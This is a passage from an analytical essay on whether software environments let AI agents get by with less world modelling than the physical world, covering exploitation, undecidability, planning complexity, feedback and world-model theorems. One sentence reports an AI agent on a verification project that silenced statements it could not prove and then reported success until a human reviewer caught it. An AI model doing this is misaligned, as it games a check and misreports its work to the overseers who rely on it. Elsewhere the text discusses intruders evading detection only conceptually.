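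Both versions implement the same specification, so an attacker who studied only the specification could not tell which was vulnerable. The attacker needs a model of the real program, including how it arranges data in memory. Such a model can be hard to build because the states of a weird machine and the effects of its instructions are unknown at the start. Dullien gives several cases in which experts wrongly thought that nobody could exploit a flaw.

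However, the attacker's model does not have to be complete, because one working sequence of inputs is enough, and Dullien expects that a typical flaw can be exploited in a great many ways. Some intrusions involve no weird machine. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password, the server behaves exactly as its specification requires, and the intruder is uncertain about other things, such as what the account can reach.

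### How far code and copies close the gap

A defender of the premise can concede all of this and reply that agents need not rely on specifications, because they can often read the source code and documentation or run an exact copy of the program. A copy made with the same compiler and settings, on the same hardware, will reproduce the program's bugs and undefined behaviour.

An agent with a copy of a program can find bugs by running it on many inputs, without having to predict which ones will cause trouble. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression library, and proved in Lean that decompressing any compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that a Claude agent, given a copy without the proofs or documentation, ran the code on more than 105 million test inputs in about 19 hours. It found no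 memory errors in the compiled lean-zip code, but found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. It also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had verified.

Reading code requires more modelling by the agent, although the work can be divided into small pieces. *FM-Agent* (2026) presents a system in which language models write a specification for each part of a large program and then reason through whether the code satisfies it. The system found 339 bugs in CCC, a C compiler, compared with 57 found by simply asking language models whether the code met its specification. The difference suggests that an agent gets much more from source code by working out what each piece does to the state.

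AI may also increase the amount of software that has a formal specification. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. Lean (2026) reports that Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in the form its engineers write it. Philipp estimates that AI agents on his own project needed 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable verification by hand would have, though this rests on a single comparison. One of his agents silenced statements it could not prove and then reported success, and a human reviewer had to catch this.

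By November 2026, AI agents had written all the code and proofs for a set of proof-checking programs, while a human reviewed only the specifications (Philipp, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, 2026). The project found defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, the automatic reasoning programs on which many security analyses depend. Some of these solvers returned "no solution" for problems that had one. In a security analysis, that error could lead to the conclusion that no attack exists when one does.

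Manufacturers publish specifications for motors and bolts, but nobody has written one for a cluttered kitchen or a wet road, and nobody can copy either exactly and try 105 million actions on the copy overnight. Software has an advantage here, even though its specifications are often missing or wrong. Intruders often lack the code unless the program is open source, and even an operator's copy may no longer match the live server. Some questions about a program's future behaviour also have no general method of solution, even for someone who has the exact code.

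## Undecidability and irreducibility as limits on prediction

An agent may have a program's exact code, its input and a perfect copy of the machine it runs on, and still be unable to predict what the program will do. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem, the simple question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, is undecidable.

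The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that somebody has written a program H that takes any program P and any input x, and always determines correctly whether P stops on x. We can then use H to write another program, D. Given a program P, D runs H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own code. If the result is yes, D goes into an endless loop. If the result is no, D stops. Now run D with its own code as the input:

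$$D(D)\ \text{stops} \iff H(D, D) = \text{no} \iff D(D)\ \text{does not stop}$$

The second step holds because we assumed that H is always right. The result is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) lists several that matter to engineers, such as whether a program uses memory safely and whether two programs are equivalent. For example, a tool that could always determine whether a program will ever delete the customer database would also solve the halting problem. For any calculation, someone could write a program that performs the calculation and then deletes the database. The program would delete the database only if the calculation stopped, so the tool would also determine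 whether the calculation stops.

### Leaking rights and detecting viruses

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, found the same limit in the rules that control who may use which files. Their model is a table with a row for each user or running program and a column for each thing they might want to use. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. One command, for instance, lets a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can add a particular right to a cell that did not already contain it. You might want to know this before you share a file with a colleague, who may be able to pass the access on.

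Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable by making the table imitate a Turing machine, the abstract computer from Turing's proof, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row of the table stands for one cell of the tape. "Own" rights link each cell to the next, and other rights record the symbols and the machine's current position. Each command carries out one move. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can always determine whether that will happen, even though all the rules in this model are explicit and nothing in the table is hidden.

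The proof depends on commands that create new users or files, because they let the table grow without limit. Without such commands the question is decidable, although deciding it may still take an impractical amount of time. In the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their theorem should not discourage people who verify operating systems. It only means that they have to work on restricted classes of system, or on one system at a time.

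The safety question is also easier for an intruder, who needs to find only one sequence of commands that leaks a right, than for a defender, who has to rule out every sequence. Harrison and colleagues discussed this for systems in which each command makes a single change. A leak in such a system always has a short proof, though the proof may be hard to find, but safety probably does not. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the argument that a leak always has a short proof.

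*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) applied Turing's style of argument to programs that spread by inserting copies of themselves into other programs. Suppose a detector can always determine correctly whether any given program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector clears it. The detector is wrong about this program whatever it reports. Cohen added that a detector for any one virus is possible, and that an attacker who knows how a detector works can write a virus that escapes it. In practice, defenders have to accept some false alarms and missed viruses.

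### Finite systems and the cost of planning

These proofs assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of states, and if it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. So in principle we can find out whether a program stops by running it until it stops or repeats a state. But one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, or about $10^{2466}$, so the wait could be very long.

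Networks have the same problem. Take a network of 50 machines, and suppose that only six yes-or-no facts about each machine matter, such as whether it is switched on and whether it has the latest security update. The number of possible states is

$$2^{50 \times 6} = 2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$$

Listing the 300 facts is easy, but to keep a complete belief state, an agent that does not know them needs a probability for each of the $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. As Liberatore (2004) explains, researchers therefore describe such environments by their variables instead of listing their states.

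Hidden state also makes it harder to choose what to do. Suppose an agent must plan 20 actions and may see any of ten observations after each one. If it could observe nothing, its plan would be a single list of 20 actions. With observations, a full plan has to say what to do after every possible history, and there are already $10^{19}$ histories by the time of the last action. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how hard it is to find the best plan in each case:

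| What the agent observes | Difficulty of finding the best plan |
|---|---|
| The whole state | Solvable in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size |
| Nothing | NP-complete, so probably not solvable in polynomial time |
| Part of the state (a POMDP) | PSPACE-complete, so even less likely to be solvable in polynomial time |

They also showed that, even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent in a POMDP most likely could not follow the best plan efficiently as events unfolded. Settling for a nearly optimal plan does not generally help either. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result close to the best one unless some widely held beliefs about computational complexity are wrong.

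The table measures difficulty against the number of states, which is already astronomical for the network of 50 machines. In *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997), Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues also examined more compact descriptions and found that some versions of the planning problem are provably intractable.

Planning can be undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan's chance of reaching a goal exceeds a given threshold, such as 90%. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that this holds even in the simplest case, where the agent observes nothing. Even if the environment has only a few states, the agent can hold infinitely many beliefs about which state it is in. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable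 Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) reports that limiting the agent to a finite memory does not remove the difficulty.

None of these planning results depends on whether the environment is digital. A household robot that cannot see into closed cupboards faces the same kind of problem as an intruder who doesn't know which machines a network contains. The results also concern guaranteeing the best plan, or one close to it, in every possible case. People routinely act under partial observability without such guarantees, and software agents can too.

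### Computational irreducibility

A process can be decidable, fully observed and still slow to predict. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) calls a process computationally irreducible if its outcome can be found only by following every step or watching it happen. Its main examples are cellular automata, rows or grids of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule.

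For some automata, you can predict a later state without computing every step in between. In rule 90, each cell is 0 or 1, and it becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After 1,024 steps, a cell will be 1 if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start.

Rule 110 is almost as simple. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. But rule 110 is universal, which means that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. A large shortcut that worked for every starting row would therefore speed up programs of every kind.

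Wolfram conjectured that irreducibility is common in nature, but the conjecture is hard to state precisely. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that the intuitive definition, which requires any program predicting an automaton to pass through the automaton's own states, is too strict. A program could compute a slightly altered version of every row and correct the alteration at the end. It would never pass through the automaton's actual states, but it would hardly be a shortcut. Defining irreducibility purely by speed is also difficult, because a program that already contains the answer to one particular question can print it, and because a standard theorem allows almost any Turing machine to be replaced by one that is faster by a constant factor.

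Zwirn and Delahaye proposed a definition of irreducibility that requires any method of computing a process's outcome to follow approximately the same path as the process itself. They proved that no computation can find the outcome of such a process faster than simulating it. However, *Free agency and determinism* (2021) observes that it is unclear how many functions meet the definition. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports earlier work suggesting that irreducibility may depend on how one represents a problem. The evidence about universal machines is firmer. Zwirn and Delahaye show that nobody can speed up a universal machine by much more than a logarithmic factor across all the programs it might run, though this does not prove that any particular program lacks a shortcut.

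Even an irreducible process may be predictable in outline. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped neighbouring cells of an automaton into larger cells and looked at the result only once every few steps. They then searched for a new rule that would describe the larger cells correctly. If $F$ is the original rule, $C$ is the grouping and $k$ is the number of steps between looks, the new rule $G$ must satisfy

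$$C(F^k(x)) = G(C(x))$$

for every starting row $x$. In other words, grouping the cells and applying the new rule once must give the same result as running the original rule for $k$ steps and then grouping the cells. Israeli and Goldenfeld found such rules for automata in all four of Wolfram's classes, including at least one that is universal. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that rule 110 itself turned into a much simpler, predictable system.

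The method works by discarding information, so its value depends on the question. If a server has 60 gigabytes of free disk space and its logs grow by 2 gigabytes a day, an operator can predict that the disk will fill in about 30 days without tracing a single request. But an attacker who can flip one bit of Dullien's linked-list server, described earlier, needs to know exactly what that bit does, so an outline of the server's behaviour would be no use.

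### Programs that people actually write

The undecidability theorems show only that every method fails on some programs. They do not say how common those programs are, and most programs that people write are meant to be understandable. Consider this loop, in which x and y start as any two whole numbers:

- While x is greater than 0, subtract y from x, then add 1 to y.

If x starts at 10 and y at −3, x goes 13, 15, 16, 16, 15, 13, 10, 6, 1, −5, and the loop stops. Running the loop from every possible start would take forever, but we can prove that it always stops if we ignore the limit on how large a number the computer can store. Each time round, y rises by 1, so it must eventually become positive. From then on x falls every time, so it must eventually reach zero or less, which stops the loop.

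*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RAINFALL, a system that uses a language model to prove that programs stop. The model proposes ranking functions, and a conventional verification tool checks them. A ranking function is a quantity that falls each time round a loop and cannot fall forever, so finding one proves that the loop stops. If a check fails, the system returns the reason to the model, which tries again. Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved that 333 of 358 terminating C programs stop. PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of the 2026 software-verification competition, proved 311, and the two together proved 346. Since the verifier checks every proposal, a bad guess wastes time but does not produce a false proof.

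RAINFALL reports "unknown" if it fails to find a proof. Static analysis, the examination of programs without running them, generally handles undecidability this way. A tool that can answer "unknown" can be right every time it answers "yes" or "no". Harrison and colleagues compared this approach to checking the grammars of programming languages. Whether a grammar is ambiguous is undecidable in general, but a standard test can certify the grammars of most programming languages as unambiguous. A grammar that fails the test may still be unambiguous.

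The argument from typical programs is weaker when attackers are involved. A programmer is unlikely to write something like Cohen's virus by accident, but someone who wants to defeat a detector has a reason to. An operator can reasonably expect a colleague's code to be understandable, but not malware.

### Language models and the halting problem

Language models can often judge whether a program will stop. Meta's Code World Model team tested this on 230 small Python programs, half of which never stop on some input. Their model and Qwen3-32B both scored about 94% when they could reason first, according to *CWM*. When they had to answer immediately, they scored 37% and 49% respectively, no better than always answering that the program stops. The team had expected the task to be difficult because the general problem is undecidable.

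The team also warned against reading too much into the result, since real software may contain hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for each infinite one. Suppose a model classifies each kind correctly 94% of the time and examines 1,000 terminating loops and one infinite loop. It will raise about 60 false alarms and probably catch the infinite loop, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be correct.

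Sultan and colleagues ran a harder test with 2,328 C programs from the 2025 software-verification competition. Its scoring penalises overconfidence, with a correct "stops" earning 2 points and a wrong one losing 32. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and recorded "unknown" unless all ten agreed. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third among the competition's specialised tools.

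The models were much worse at proving their answers. For a program that can run forever, the competition requires a description of an endless path through it, which an automatic checker validates. GPT-5 gave a valid description for only 41.4% of the non-terminating programs it correctly identified. Scores also fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads, or sequences of instructions, at once. Changing the names of functions and variables made no difference, so memorisation probably does not explain the good results.

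These results suggest that language models do more than trace programs line by line. No finite trace can show that a program runs forever, and Rahmani found that the space for a trace may run out long before the program stops. To answer correctly, a model has to find a pattern that covers all the remaining steps, as in the argument about x and y. RAINFALL shows that such arguments can also come with a proof.

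### Undecidable questions in physics

Undecidability also arises in physical systems, so it does not by itself make the physical world easier to predict than software. Wolfram noted that people can build universal computers from electric circuits, networks of chemical reactions, and gases of hard spheres that bounce off obstacles. In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions can simulate a Turing machine. Almost any question about such a particle's long-term motion is therefore undecidable, even if we know exactly where it starts and how fast it is moving.

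Some questions about materials are also undecidable. The spectral gap is the difference between the lowest energy a quantum system can have and the next lowest, and it determines much of how a material behaves at low temperatures. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), designed systems in which the existence of a gap depends on whether a particular Turing machine stops, so no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether it has a gap. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) shows that an algorithm can calculate better and better upper limits on the gap in an infinitely large system, but no algorithm can do the same for lower limits. Similarly, running a program can show that it stops but never that it will run forever.

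These results concern infinitely large materials or unlimited time, much as the halting problem concerns unlimited memory. For real computers and pieces of metal, the practical limits are how much computation the prediction takes and what the agent can find out about the starting state. Software has an advantage on the second limit. Zwirn and Delahaye note that in chaotic physical systems, tiny differences at the start can lead to very different outcomes, so long-term prediction would require infinitely precise measurements. A program's starting state is a finite number of bits, which an agent with enough access can copy exactly.

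### Which meaning of "less" is affected

These limits apply most directly to the idea that software demands less of an agent because the world model can be outside the agent. Turing's proof applies to every algorithm, including language models, verification tools and simulators. An exact copy of a program can follow an irreducible process without the mistakes a language model makes when it tries to do so. But the copy must take as many steps as the original, and it can't show that something will never happen. An operator who must be sure that a new program will never delete customer data needs a proof, or a restriction that makes deletion impossible.

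An intruder seldom needs such a guarantee, and where a trial run is possible, one successful trial is enough to show that an attack works. The theorems therefore give little support to the view that agents are harmless because they cannot predict everything a computer will do.

The state counts also give reason to doubt that digital environments have a smaller state. However, the theorems do not show that software is hard to learn about. An agent could learn rule 110 from a few rows of examples and still have no general shortcut for predicting the millionth row.

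## Quick feedback and how much an agent must predict

An agent seldom has to predict what a program will do a million steps from now, because it can often run the program and see. Feedback can replace prediction whenever an agent can see what its action did, try something else if the result is wrong, and undo any damage. Programming is close to ideal for this because tests may finish in seconds and version control can restore the code as it was before the last edit. An agent can therefore make a change without knowing whether it will work.

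This makes a large difference on long tasks. Suppose a task has 32 steps, the agent gets each one right with probability 98%, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. If the agent never checks its work, its chance of success is

$$0.98^{32} \approx 0.52$$

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors. Only 0.2% of steps then leave an error behind, and the chance of success becomes

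$$0.998^{32} \approx 0.94$$

Without feedback, the agent would have to make only a tenth as many errors to succeed as often. If it noticed nine in ten errors but could undo only half of those, it would succeed about 70% of the time.

### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known argument for relying on feedback. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he wrote that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and contains every detail. On this view, a robot needs little internal description of its surroundings if it senses them "appropriately and often enough".

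Brooks built robots that worked this way. One of them, Allen, treated each sonar echo as a force pushing it away from an obstacle, added up the forces and moved in the resulting direction. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, could avoid obstacles, wander and follow moving objects using a program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. Most of the robots had internal clocks that ticked every 0.04 seconds. A robot that can react that often can avoid bumping into a person without predicting where they will be in a minute.

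Brooks's robots were physical, and he was arguing against researchers whose programs manipulated abstract symbols. The feedback argument therefore applies to the physical world too, and it favours software only if feedback is quicker or cheaper there. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as environments for research on agents, partly because experiments with software take relatively little money, effort and expertise.

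Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning. People doing a jigsaw puzzle, for instance, can use the table as external memory and keep looking for a piece that fits. But this works only if the agent knows where and when to look, and Kirsh argued that some kinds of perception, learning and control require concepts or are much simpler with them. An operator's agent has the same problem when payments fail. It may have permission to read thousands of log files, but it needs some idea of how the system works to choose which ones to open.

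### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that feedback cannot fully replace a model in an agent that is good at many long tasks. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities of moving between states. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and sees the whole state at every step.

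The agent's goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach state A, then take action B, then return to A". The goal depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The theorem does not require the agent to be perfect. Regret is the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible one, and here a failure rate $\delta$ limits it. For every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$, the agent must satisfy

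$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta) \times P(\text{best possible agent achieves } \psi)$$

If $\delta$ is 0.25 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

A world model, in this setting, is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues showed how to work out these estimates from the agent's choices, without looking inside it. Take a server that has crashed and a restart that fixes it 80% of the time. Someone asks the agent to go through 100 crashes and restarts and gives it a choice of two goals:

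- At most $r$ of the restarts succeed.
- More than $r$ of the restarts succeed.

The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A good agent chooses the second goal when $r$ is 10, because about 80 restarts will probably succeed, and the first when $r$ is 95. If the questioner raises $r$ one step at a time, the best possible agent switches at $r = 80$, which reveals that the probability is about 80%. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so its choices give a less exact estimate. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a complete model of the environment.

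If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the restart, with $P = 0.8$, this gives:

| Goal depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 19 percentage points |
| 101 | 0.1 | 6 percentage points |
| 101 | 0.9 | 18 percentage points |
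| 1,001 | 0.9 | 6 percentage points |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent on very long tasks must still have an accurate model. For agents that are nearly perfect on long tasks, the model's error shrinks faster than the formula suggests, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose a command has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting a database. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101, the formula allows an estimate anywhere from zero to almost six times the true probability. An agent can therefore be good at a wide range of tasks and still know very little about an unlikely disaster.

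Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The world models recovered from the agents' choices were still accurate on average, and their error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to achieve goals of greater depth $n$.

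A second theorem exempts agents that care only about the result of their next action. To get a server running in one step, an agent has to know that a restart is more likely to work than waiting, but not whether the restart works 80% of the time or 30%. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent always chooses correctly.

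### Why feedback is not enough

The agents in the main theorem already receive perfect feedback, because they see the complete state after every action. In the server example, the agent sees whether each restart worked before it performs the next. But it must choose between the two goals before the first restart, when it has none of that feedback.

The goals also allow no second attempts. If the agent fails at a sub-goal that it must achieve in the next step, it fails at the whole goal. An agent that can try again needs to predict much less. As part of their proof, Richens and colleagues showed that an agent in this kind of environment can always reach a chosen state eventually by taking actions that might bring it closer and, if one goes wrong, starting again from wherever it lands. It has to know which actions have some chance of helping, but not how large that chance is.

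Feedback therefore saves the most modelling when an agent can retry as often as it likes, and less when it must commit first. For example, an operator may have one night to move a company's database and two ways of doing it. The operator needs a good estimate of which is more likely to finish by morning, because progress reports during the night will come too late to help with that choice.

### Agents that cannot see the whole state

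Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn when some of the state is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to this case and to agents that choose partly at random. The extension requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives does at least half as well as one that picks the better alternative, so an agent allowed a failure rate of one half could make every choice by coin toss, and its choices would reveal nothing about what it knows.

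The extension holds even if every state looks exactly the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. An agent watching a blank screen can still be asked to bet on whether more than 80 of 100 restarts will succeed, and to bet well it must know how often restarts work. After betting, it can act at random, since the goals have no time limit and random actions will eventually produce the 100 restarts. Cifuentes notes that the agent may achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has, and that the result might not hold if speed mattered.

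The result also fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. An agent whose goal is to make a shop's website display "payment received" may need no model of the bank behind it, but if the goal is for the money to arrive, the agent has to know how often that message is wrong. How people define and check success therefore affects how much an agent has to learn about hidden state.

### What the theorem leaves open

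For a given goal depth and failure rate, the theorem guarantees the same accuracy in digital and physical environments. It does not cover how many transitions each environment has or how hard they are to learn, so a server room could still be easier or harder to model than a kitchen.

The assumptions fit both domains imperfectly. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file can't return to a state that contained it, just as a robot can't unbreak a glass. Transition probabilities change when an administrator installs an update or a defender reacts to an intruder. Richens and colleagues expect that more realistic environments would place tighter limits on agents, but they did not prove this.

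The theorem also covers only agents that are good at a broad set of goals. A program that restarts a server whenever it stops responding may be very useful without containing a model of anything else. Because the method uses only the agent's choices, it cannot show where the model is or whether the agent uses it to plan. If a language model gets its predictions by querying a database or running a copy of the program, the recovered model describes the whole system, including those tools.

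A sceptic therefore cannot consistently claim that agents in an environment of this kind have no world models and also that they are good at many long tasks. Good performance on long and varied tasks is evidence of a world model somewhere in the system, but it is weaker evidence than the theorem would provide, because practical tests don't include the carefully constructed choices that the proof relies on.

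### When digital feedback is slow

Richens and colleagues point out that if nobody can learn an environment's dynamics in advance, an agent has to learn while it acts, and the speed of interaction limits how fast it can learn. Software is often fast, but training a single machine-learning model can take days. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) attributes the uneven record of reinforcement learning, described earlier, to the time, money and risk that interaction involves.

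Slow feedback also makes learning less stable. To save time, developers usually run many copies of an agent at once and update it as results come in. If a result takes hours to arrive, the agent may have changed a great deal since it took the action. The standard correction multiplies the result's influence by the ratio

$$\frac{\text{probability that the current agent would take the action}}{\text{probability that the old agent took it}}$$

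If each update makes an action 5% more likely, the ratio after 50 updates is $1.05^{50}$, or about 11.5. A few old results can then dominate the learning. Common training methods limit the ratio to prevent this, but if they limit it for every result, the agent learns almost nothing.

Yang proposes that agents do most of their practice in a learned world model and act in the real environment only occasionally, to collect data and check the results. The world model would predict what happens after each action and how well the agent has done, and would also generate realistic tasks. It could also estimate how long actions would take, so that an agent could try quick ones before committing to one that takes hours.

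### Predicting experiments instead of running them

*MLE-World*, which Yang co-authored, tests part of this proposal. The researchers trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on records of about 497,000 machine-learning programs, more than half of which had crashed or run out of time. The model reads a program, a summary of its data, a list of the installed software and the time limit. It predicts what the program will print, including any error message and the validation score, which the program computes on a held-out part of its training data.

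On 1,700 new programs, the finished MLE-World model's predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time. The lower figures given earlier, 59.4% and 62.8%, came from an experiment comparing ways to train it. The best general-purpose model in the test was much larger but had no special training, and it scored 41.1%. MLE-World predicted every syntax error, since these are visible in the code. It was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time.

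The researchers then gave the predictions to an agent that writes programs for machine-learning competitions. At each step, the agent considered four candidate programs and ran at most one, using a confidence score to decide whether to run it or trust the prediction. The agent generally needed less confidence to skip running a program it expected to succeed, because a faulty program usually crashes within seconds, while a successful one has to finish training.

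| | Average position on the competition leaderboards (percentile) | Hours spent running programs, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a world model | 45.4 | 9.94 |
| Best agent with MLE-World and the confidence check | 55.4 | 5.68 |

The confidence check cut the time spent running programs by 30% to 40% across five ways of using the predictions. The evidence that it improved results is weaker. Each version had only three runs per competition, and for the best agent in the table, the check improved the average position by 4.1 points with a standard error of 6.4.

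When feedback is slow, a better model can partly replace it, even in a fully digital environment. But this model was trained on half a million earlier runs on the same 17 competitions. On three competitions that were not in its training data, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for the best general-purpose model. Software makes it fairly easy to collect so many records, which supports the claim that digital environments are easier to learn, but does not show that agents can manage with less accurate predictions there.

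### When feedback is costly or final

Even fast feedback can come too late to prevent harm. Clicking a button in a banking app takes almost no time, but Yang warns that an agent practising on a live account could move somebody's money or take other actions it can't reverse. Agents have already damaged live systems. Knight Capital's faulty server, described earlier, sent real orders to the market, and discovering that they were wrong did not undo the losses.

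An imitation of the app avoids this danger, but it may not behave like the original. Yang notes that a world model can copy the appearance of a payment page, while the code that processes the payment stays on the company's own computers. An agent trained on the copy may therefore fail on the real service.

Each time an intruder probes a network for information, the probe may alert a defender. If every probe had a 2% chance of being noticed, an intruder who made 32 of them would stay undetected only about 52% of the time, the same figure as for the agent that never checks its work. Here, checking more often makes detection more likely. An intruder who can correctly guess what a machine would reveal has no need to probe it, so a good world model is more useful in a defended network than in one nobody is watching.

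## What the physical world demands of a model

A robot that loads a dishwasher can't try again with a plate it has broken, and it may not be able to see what would have saved the plate. Say two fingers hold a half-kilogram plate from opposite sides, each pressing with force $N$. The plate stays put only if friction can carry its weight:

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

Here $\mu$ measures how well the surfaces grip, $m$ is the mass, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. If $\mu$ is 0.5 for a dry plate, each finger must press with about 4.9 newtons. If soap lowers $\mu$ to 0.2, each finger must press with about 12.3 newtons. A robot that presses with 8 newtons will hold the dry plate and drop the soapy one, although the two may look the same to its camera.

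Positions and forces are continuous, so a robot can only measure them approximately. A camera that points one degree off misplaces an object 60 centimetres away by about a centimetre. That error hardly matters when dropping a block into a bowl, but it does when fitting a puzzle piece into its slot. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes tests of both tasks with a robot arm controlled by GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The model got the block into the bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted the puzzle piece only twice in 20 attempts. The robot's body also changes as gears wear and rubber fingertips lose their grip, so a movement that worked last month may now miss.

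Physical processes also impose deadlines. A terminal will usually wait for the next command, but a robot that is losing its balance will fall if the next command comes too late. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) estimates that keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes a decision about every 12 milliseconds. The language models tested took 2.5 to 5 seconds per decision, even without reasoning. Researchers often avoid the problem by pausing the simulation while they wait for the model's response. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), 30 seconds of simulated walking required 250 model calls of about 40 seconds each, which took more than two and a half hours in total.

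### LeCun's argument from sensory data

LeCun argues that text contains too little information to teach a system about the physical world. In a 2024 post he estimated that a large language model learns from about $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text. A four-year-old child, he reckoned, has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the child's two optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying ten bytes per second. The child has therefore received

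$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

That is about 58 times as much as the language model, which LeCun gave as 50 times.

The multiplication is correct, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. In later talks LeCun assumed only one byte per second per fibre, which cuts the child's total to about $1.15 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. He also raised the language model's total to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. With these figures, the child has seen only about 1.3 times as much data as the model has read. The lower figure for vision is probably better. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch et al., 2006) estimates that a human retina sends roughly 10 million bits per second, or about 2.5 million bytes per second for two eyes.

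The revised argument still shows that a child learns from a very different kind of data, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to model. An uncompressed recording of an ordinary computer screen, at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 60 frames per second, produces about 370 million bytes per second. That is far more than either estimate for the eyes, even if the screen shows one unchanging line of text. LeCun answers that redundancy helps, because a system can learn to predict only data that have some structure. This is a good reason to train on video, but it does not show that vision is necessary, since people born blind also learn that cups fall and plates break.

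Video is also plentiful. LeCun himself points out that people upload about 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every half hour. But a video of someone washing dishes does not record how hard they gripped the plate, and a robot needs that information.

### Action data and simulation

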